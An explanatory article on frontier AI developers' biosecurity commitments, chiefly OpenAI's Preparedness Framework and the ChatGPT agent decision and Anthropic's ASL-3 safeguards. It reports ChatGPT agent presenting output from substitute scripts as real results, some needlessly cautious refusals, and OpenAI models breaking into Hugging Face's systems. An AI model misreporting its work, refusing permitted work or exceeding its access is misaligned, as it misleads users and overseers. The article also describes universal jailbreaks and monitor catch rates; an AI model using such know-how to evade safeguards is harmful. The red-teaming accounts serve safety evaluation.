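# Biosecurity commitments of frontier AI developers: safety frameworks, biodefense funding and conflicts of interest

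## Why AI developers make biosecurity commitments

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about biosecurity, which means protecting biological agents and the knowledge of how to make them from misuse or accidental release. Most of these promises are now in safety frameworks, published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will add at each capability level. The companies have also begun to contribute money, staff and free use of their models to biodefense, which means detecting, withstanding and treating biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

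Both responses arise because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that vaccine developers and weapon developers need a lot of the same knowledge. AI models now have a good deal of it. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, which is a much weaker conclusion than finding that they would.

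Evidence of attempted misuse comes mostly from the companies themselves. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* reported that five of the cases came from biological research and that Anthropic informed government bodies. But a suspicious request does not establish what the user meant to do with the answer.

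A general-purpose chatbot could assist with many crimes, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles to biological attacks. Anthropic still describes the danger as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large it is. Other companies also prioritize biology. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed biological threats under all of them except Cohere's.

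### The two threat models

A threat model is an account of who might do harm, with what help and by what route. Developers work with two. In the first, a novice with some basic scientific training uses an AI model to reproduce a known biological agent. In the second, a trained expert uses it to make something new, and possibly worse than anything that exists. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) covers both. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry consortium Frontier Model Forum, calls help for novices "lowering barriers to entry" and help for experts "raising the ceiling of harm".

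AI help for novices worries people because many more people have a science degree and an internet connection than have years of training in virology. Help for experts involves few people but a worse outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found full consensus among companies only on the need to measure help for low-skilled actors, although several had also set a threshold for experts.

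Developers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. In a hypothetical example, if 10 in 100 people complete a task using only the internet and 30 in 100 complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift can be expressed as 20 percentage points or as a tripling. Nearly every framework requires the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" before the developer must act, but none of these words has an agreed value. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment.

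The comparison group is a second weakness. Some companies use a fixed baseline from the past (OpenAI chose the tools of 2021, Anthropic the online resources of 2023), while others compare a new model with what is publicly available today. If the baseline moves, each model may appear to add little beyond the last one, so that no model crosses the threshold even if the total increase is large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic every year, since a real attacker would have today's tools.

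### Why the laboratory is still a barrier

Besides knowing what to do, a would-be biological attacker has to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out complex procedures that often fail. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down, such as how a reaction looks when it is ready. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think these obstacles are still serious for novices. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough, so it treats its novice threshold as a trigger for more assessment or more safeguards, without claiming that a model past the threshold makes an attack likely.

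How long the barrier will hold is disputed. OpenAI calls it "not absolute". Models can already supply some tacit knowledge, for instance by troubleshooting over live video. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says cloud laboratories, where customers order automated experiments remotely, may also spread skills once confined to specialists, though people are still essential to running them. Anthropic also points to a small pilot it ran in 2024, in which eight people tried basic laboratory tasks. Those with AI help did no better than the rest, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many suppose. A trial of eight people doing simple tasks is weak evidence either way. And if novices do well with the internet alone, that casts as much doubt on the claim that AI makes the difference as on the claim that laboratory work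 is a barrier.

An attacker has to carry out physical steps, so some of the most useful defenses don't involve AI models. The main example is DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers of made-to-order DNA check both the orders and the customers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined others in signing an open letter that asked the US Congress for stricter legal controls on such orders, Berliner Zeitung reported.

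### How a safety framework works

A framework links a threat model to a decision about whether to release an AI model. The company chooses a threat and sets a threshold, the point at which its model would make that threat much worse. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four ways to set the threshold. A company can use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model knows about biology. It can estimate the probability and severity of harm, which matter most but are very hard to estimate reliably. It can describe a concrete scenario and assess how much the model would help someone carry it out. Or it can name a capability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known biological agent. Most companies use capabilities as a compromise between ease of measurement and relevance to harm.

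Testers next evaluate the model by giving it sets of laboratory questions and asking biosecurity experts to probe it for dangerous help, a practice called red-teaming. They also run uplift studies, which compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not. Researchers can rarely test dangerous tasks directly because of laws, arms-control treaties and the danger of publishing the results, so they use harmless stand-ins such as growing low-risk bacteria. No single test can establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging on the accumulated evidence, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

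The framework calls for safeguards if the model reaches the threshold or the company cannot rule that out. Some safeguards limit how people can use the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and suspending suspicious accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without filters. Strict filters also block honest scientists, so companies offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. In June 2025, OpenAI said it would withhold step-by-step laboratory detail from the general public while preparing fuller access for vetted institutions.

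The developer then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found written conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, in February 2026. Outsiders may contribute tests or advice, but the company that hopes to sell the model chooses the threshold, decides what counts as "significant" and judges whether its own safeguards suffice.

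### From voluntary promises to published frameworks

Biological risk became part of AI companies' formal promises on July 21, 2023, when seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for risks in areas including biosecurity. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), more specifically commits them to examine how their systems could lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Eight more companies joined that September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence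 Companies* (White House, 2023).

The 2023 commitments were mostly to test models and report the results. They covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and they set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model. The text describes red-teaming as essential to successful products and public confidence as well as to national security, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Signing is therefore consistent with real worry about weapons, commercial interest, or the hope of shaping future regulation.

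Thresholds came from the companies' own frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In October, OpenAI (2023) presented its planned Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on the July commitments, and it published the framework in December. Google DeepMind also had a framework by the time governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

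At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to adopt a practice that three already followed. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as American firms. The strongest clause in the full text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The text does not mention biology, and it lets each company define its own severe risks, with input from governments "as appropriate". In a separate statement, described in the UK government's *New commitment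 to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 governments named help with biological and chemical weapons as a severe risk.

Signatories followed through unevenly. Just before the French summit, OpenAI reported on its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) and cited its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk. But by December 2025, METR counted twenty signatories and only twelve published frameworks. By then lawmakers had begun to make the practice compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still define their own thresholds.

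### Biodefense ties and conflicts of interest

In the White House commitments, companies also promised to use AI against "society's greatest challenges", giving cancer, climate change and cyber threats as examples. Biodefense was not among them, but companies have since moved into it quickly. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety and security were becoming sectors that would "pencil out for investors", and that it would actively help speed this up. Governments want the help, and public-private partnerships have become the key feature of the US national response, according to a workshop summary by CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. CGSR also warns that almost no one works where the public and private sides meet. With so few such people, the same experts may well end up advising governments, testing models and taking company money.

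Ties between developers and biodefense take several forms:

- Equity: the developer buys shares in a biodefense company, as OpenAI did with the start-ups Valthos and Red Queen Bio. It gains if the company's products sell.
- Grants: the developer gives money and owns nothing in return, though the recipient may hope for another grant.
- Model credits or access: the developer gives prepaid use of its models in place of cash, or opens capabilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, largely in this form, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a reprint of the British government's announcement.
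- Paid evaluation: the developer pays outsiders to test its models or to study the risk. Anthropic, for example, co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.
- In-house work: the developer does the biology itself. In September 2026 Anthropic presented its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, after reportedly paying about $400 million in shares for the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio, as Berliner Zeitung reported. This is general biological research, of which biodefense is at most a part.

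Any of these can create a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgment that ought to serve another purpose. A company with a model to sell has a reason to understate biological risk, and an evaluator who wants the next contract may have a reason to do the same. A company that owns shares in biodefense start-ups, which can be the same company that sells the model, has some reason to overstate the risk, because fear of an attack brings those start-ups customers.

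Someone can have a conflict of interest and still make sound judgments. An evaluator paid by a developer has a conflict even if they report that the developer's model is dangerous. A record of payments therefore doesn't prove bias. Proof might be a pattern of paid evaluators rating models safer than unpaid evaluators do on the same evidence, or internal documents showing that a company loosened a threshold so that a profitable model would pass.

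## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the ChatGPT agent decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the company's first procedure for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replaced it with a second version on April 15, 2025. Three months later, the company applied the new version to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI decided to treat the agent as capable of helping novices create biological weapons, although it said it had no definitive evidence of this capability.

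### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and leaves smaller harms to its other policies. It closely tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and testers can measure it. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI thinks three areas qualify: biology and chemistry (which it treats as one), cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. In the first area, it mostly tests biology because a biological attack could be worse than a chemical one.

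Each area has two thresholds. For biology and chemistry they are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
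| What OpenAI fears | More frequent and more likely terrorist attacks with known agents | Millions of deaths, with few defenses available |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

A "novice" here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes a biology undergraduate but probably not someone with no science background. The High threshold covers novices and known threats, and the first half of the Critical threshold covers experts and new threats, so neither covers an expert who uses a model to reproduce a known threat faster. OpenAI noticed this gap when it prepared ChatGPT agent for release and added safeguards for that case, although the framework did not require them.

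To release a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't say how low the remaining risk must be. Like other developers, it also doesn't put a number on "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard "super vague". Its complaint is mostly that, although the listed safeguards against misuse are sensible, a reader can't tell how well they would have to work.

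### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance. Reaching it suggests that the model may have High or Critical capability, but does not settle the question by itself. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

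If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways someone could still cause severe harm, the protection against each, and how well that protection performed in tests. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing further or adding safeguards.

The group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and outside testing is "available and feasible", but the framework gives them no vote.

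### If a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI reserved the right to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the new version, repeats most of these conditions.

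The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what is already available. If an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict filters on ChatGPT prevent less harm but hinder honest biologists just as much. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one. This goes further than the text, since a rival's release allows weaker safeguards only under the conditions above and is never enough by itself to justify releasing a model. Fortune's reading has some basis, though, because the clause does cover Critical models.

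If every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful company would set the minimum standard, because everyone else would only have to stay a little above it. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses that risk. The Safety Advisory Group also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI did not invoke the clause for ChatGPT agent.

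### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach High soon, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with it, explains why OpenAI treated the model as High. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that level, and the new one was slightly better. Improvements that may each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold, so OpenAI preferred to act before it was sure this had happened. This is a sensible way to handle a baseline that moves with each new model.

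The test results were uneven. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, supplied 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. ChatGPT agent did no better on them than earlier models, though every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI also gave the models 108 published laboratory protocols with planted errors and asked for the fix in a short written answer. ChatGPT agent scored highest among the models, but below both the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) and their consensus score (54%). On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

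ChatGPT agent outscored roughly four in five experts on one test of practical knowledge but scored below the typical expert on another. The format may explain part of this difference, since choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing it. Another set of long-form questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, and the model scored above 20% on each. OpenAI concluded that models with web access seem able to pull together information from every stage, but 20% means little without a human score for comparison. The system card also doesn't give the score at which OpenAI would have declared the threshold crossed, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how close the decision was.

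Eight SecureBio staff who worked with the model directly found more to worry about. They concluded that it performed at about the level of OpenAI's earlier o3 model on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. They considered some of this ability qualitatively new and useful to a malicious actor. On ten very hard biology questions, the model answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that depend on literature search and that o3 usually got wrong, so the result is better evidence of where the new model was stronger than of how much stronger it was overall. When the model couldn't get a protein-design tool to run, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results.

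OpenAI gave seven other experts three to five hours each with a version that had not been trained to refuse. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who could draw on their laboratory experience and judgment. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts found these limits less reassuring in the case of a novice with money and persistence.

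OpenAI relied on Signature Science, a company that does national-security work in the life sciences, to test the model against the Critical threshold. Its experts tried to get a version of the model without safeguards to help them design new threats. The model summarized the published literature well but gave no significant help with designs that were new, feasible and dangerous. The experts rated none of the conversations Critical.

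### The safeguards and the people who attacked them

OpenAI assumed that a real attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, so it used overlapping safeguards to obstruct such an effort. It sorted biological content into three groups: weaponization, high-risk dual-use work and low-risk general science. It trained the model to refuse everything in the first group and to withhold detailed, actionable help in the second. The trained model responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts that biosafety specialists had written to defeat it, up from 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. It responded safely to 96.9% of a sample resembling difficult requests from ordinary users.

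Two automated systems check what the model lets through. A fast classifier scans all ChatGPT agent traffic for biology content and catches 96% of it. A slower reasoning model then decides which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. On deliberately hard examples, this second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content. Only 65% of what it flagged was dangerous, and OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss less dangerous content. The layers' failure rates can't be multiplied to show that almost nothing gets through, because OpenAI measured them on different examples and a request disguised well enough to get past ChatGPT agent may also get past the monitor.

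Besides the filters, OpenAI uses software and human specialists to review accounts. It bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police. It also pays selected researchers to find vulnerabilities after launch. It planned a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences that would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponization. OpenAI later offered biodefense groups free access under the name Rosalind Biodefense.

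Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the cause in some of these cases and decided in the others that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three ways past some of the defenses but none past all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring but judged the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

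The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further, identifying seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. These are methods that work across many dangerous questions, and OpenAI could reproduce all seven in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched them and would let the institute test the updated system. The institute had access that ordinary attackers would lack, including to OpenAI's policies and the monitors' internal reasoning, but it worked with biological questions that OpenAI had supplied. Its success suggests that the first design fell well short of sufficient, and that treating the model as High led OpenAI to discover this before the public could.

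#### The novice experiment

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place. It recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering outside biology and gave them two one-hour written quizzes about creating a biological or toxin weapon. They could use a search engine for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

OpenAI expressed the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It had enough participants to detect a large effect, which it defined as *d* = 0.6, and tested whether the true effect was larger than that. The data did not suggest that it was for either topic (*p* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.99). These results count against a large effect but do not rule out a moderate one. On the first topic, the average rose from 44.7% without ChatGPT agent to 50.5% with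 it. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a *d* of about 0.26, and values above 0.5 would still be compatible with the data. On the second topic, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it, so there was no sign that it helped.

This is moderately good evidence that the safeguards worked against beginners who had an hour. It is weak evidence about whether the model had crossed the High threshold, because that depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The participants also lacked the laboratory experience that OpenAI's own experts thought would make the model most useful, and a written quiz can't show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

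### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept to its precautionary approach and gave the reasoning model the same High rating without definitive evidence. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 and written to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) says it has treated several models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. It also says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document uses the same biological thresholds but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3.

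OpenAI does not appear to have rated any model Critical in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical, so no earlier model had that rating in biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which lists the most important safety facts about the Astra launch, gives the model a Critical rating only for cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology. OpenAI is very unlikely to have left a Critical biology rating out of such a list, but an omission is weaker evidence than a published rating.

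Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which helps develop virology tests for AI models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that within a year he expects an alarm over AI and biology like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused in cybersecurity, and possibly a real large-scale incident.

OpenAI would probably have a different framework by the time such a moment came. In July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August it found early signs that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says more mildly that the company will "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards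 for training and for release. The post gives no date for the change and includes no new text. As of September 28, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The April 2025 version therefore seems to have remained in force at the start of October 2026.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. OpenAI also wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its measures in August were narrower. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run, and kept many Astra projects on hold until they met stricter security rules. Other Astra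 training and testing continued under those rules. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, since its posts describe stronger isolation, monitoring and testing. That is a fair reading of the words, but it means the company worked out what Critical requires while it was already building a Critical model, and announced the requirements in blog posts. The framework requires the same halt for biology.

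### Precaution and self-grading

The argument for acting early is that people could die if OpenAI rates a dangerous model too low, whereas rating a harmless model High means some biologists get unhelpful answers. The outside specialists reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent was needlessly cautious. Definitive evidence would also be hard to get from harmless stand-in tests, and the product would be in use in the meantime. OpenAI evidently thinks the approach worked, because when it announced its precautions for Astra, it cited its June 2025 steps on biology as the principle it was following.

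The decision is also some evidence against the most cynical view of self-regulation, that a company will always find its own products safe. OpenAI gave its product a higher danger rating than it could prove was warranted. It accepted false alarms and the work of repairing its defenses, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, praised the result.

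Still, a High rating is fairly easy for OpenAI to accept, because it requires the company to add safeguards and lets the company decide whether they are good enough. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High and released it the same day. A company could sincerely accept a High rating and still be unwilling to accept one that stopped a release altogether. A Critical rating could stop a release, but OpenAI has not yet publicly applied one in biology.

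The Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to repeat the precaution. When the evidence is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group may rate a model High or find that it has not crossed the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the cautious approach only as an example of what the company has done. A different group, or the same group under more competitive pressure, could reach the opposite decision on similar scores without breaking any written rule.

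OpenAI has already removed one category of risk from its framework. The first version tracked persuasion, with a Critical threshold for models that could persuade nearly anybody to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped it because, according to OpenAI, persuasion does not fit the new definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought that society's share of responsibility for the problem did not excuse OpenAI. The change shows that the company can remove a whole category of risk by its own decision, but it does not indicate that OpenAI weakened its biological rules, since biology stayed in the framework and its tests became more specific.

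Another change was less serious than it looks. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, as Fortune pointed out, and it now releases High models. But the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while High describes what the model could do without them. Readers who compare only the labels will therefore overestimate the loosening, which is a drawback of letting a company redefine its own scale, even for good reasons.

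Law limits this freedom slightly. The governance document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths, and OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes to the governance document within 30 days. That document repeats the biological thresholds but omits the instruction to halt development at Critical. OpenAI's strongest biological commitment therefore remains in the Preparedness Framework, which the company can amend most freely, through a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group and a decision by its leadership.

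Outside testers make the process harder to abuse. The UK institute found seven attacks, a result that a company might prefer not to find, and OpenAI published the number. But the public learned of it through a summary that OpenAI wrote. SecureBio ran into a more mundane limit on outside testing. The product's behavior apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it, and some scores fell below those of o3. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access, timing and publication can still supply evidence that the developer lacks, but under OpenAI's framework only the company's leadership and board can stop a release.

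## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its biological thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices significant help with biological weapons. OpenAI took much the same precaution two months later, when it rated ChatGPT agent High. Anthropic's decision followed a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and withdrawn its pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. In June 2026, it judged that one of its models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that the model had not crossed the higher of the policy's two biological thresholds.

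### Why Anthropic switched on ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, set a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, so CBRN-3 is close to OpenAI's High threshold.

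Under this policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets its Safety Advisory Group decide an unclear case either way. Once tests had failed to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's public announcement, presents the decision to apply them as proactive caution that the policy permits. That is partly true, because after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put the next one under stricter safeguards even if it had not established that they were necessary, partly to get practice in running them.

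The most direct of those tests was an uplift trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every plan had critical failures.

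In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times, so Opus 4 passed. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. That was the right reading, because with so few participants and a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

Anthropic said in the same analysis that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached that figure in this trial, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. The alternative limit Anthropic gave, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous. Anthropic also regards writing a plan as a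 much weaker test than carrying it out.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic set no pass mark for this exercise and asked the experts for a detailed report instead.

Anthropic set pass marks for two long virology tasks, in which the model worked with software tools and had to get every step right. A score below 50% would rule out the concern, and a score above 80% would count as positive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its level of concern. One score above 80% is thin evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, especially as other tests gave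 mixed results, but "could not rule out" was a mild description of these findings.

Most of this evidence came from outside Anthropic, but much of it came from one firm, Deloitte. Deloitte graded the trial, questioned the models, wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and helped develop the virology tasks with SecureBio and Signature Science, which also tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. If Deloitte's experts were wrong about what makes a weapon hard to build, the error would have affected several tests that look independent.

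### The two halves of ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two parts of ASL-3: limits on how people can use a model, and protection against theft of its weights. The limits on use mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many dangerous questions. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need help with long, failure-prone processes over many conversations, so a method that works once on one question matters much less. For the same reason, the safeguards are not designed to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

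The main defense is a pair of language-model filters called Constitutional Classifiers. One checks what the user sends and the other checks what the model produces, and either can stop the exchange. To train them, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which could be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, and which are clearly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

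Slower monitoring systems look for harmful exchanges that the filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it generates many similar attacks and retrains the filters on them, which it expects to take days or weeks. By the launch, its bounty program and other tests had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it identified remedies for them. Organizations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions from particular filters, but it continues to monitor their use.

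To meet the standard's security requirements, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. An employee who wants access to the model weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so this limit gives Anthropic time to notice a theft. About 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% expected under the standard.

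ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or employees who already have access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on May 14, 2025, shortly before the launch. It had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the threat from novices depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. That is plausible if the thief keeps the model, but less so if the thief publishes it. The change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

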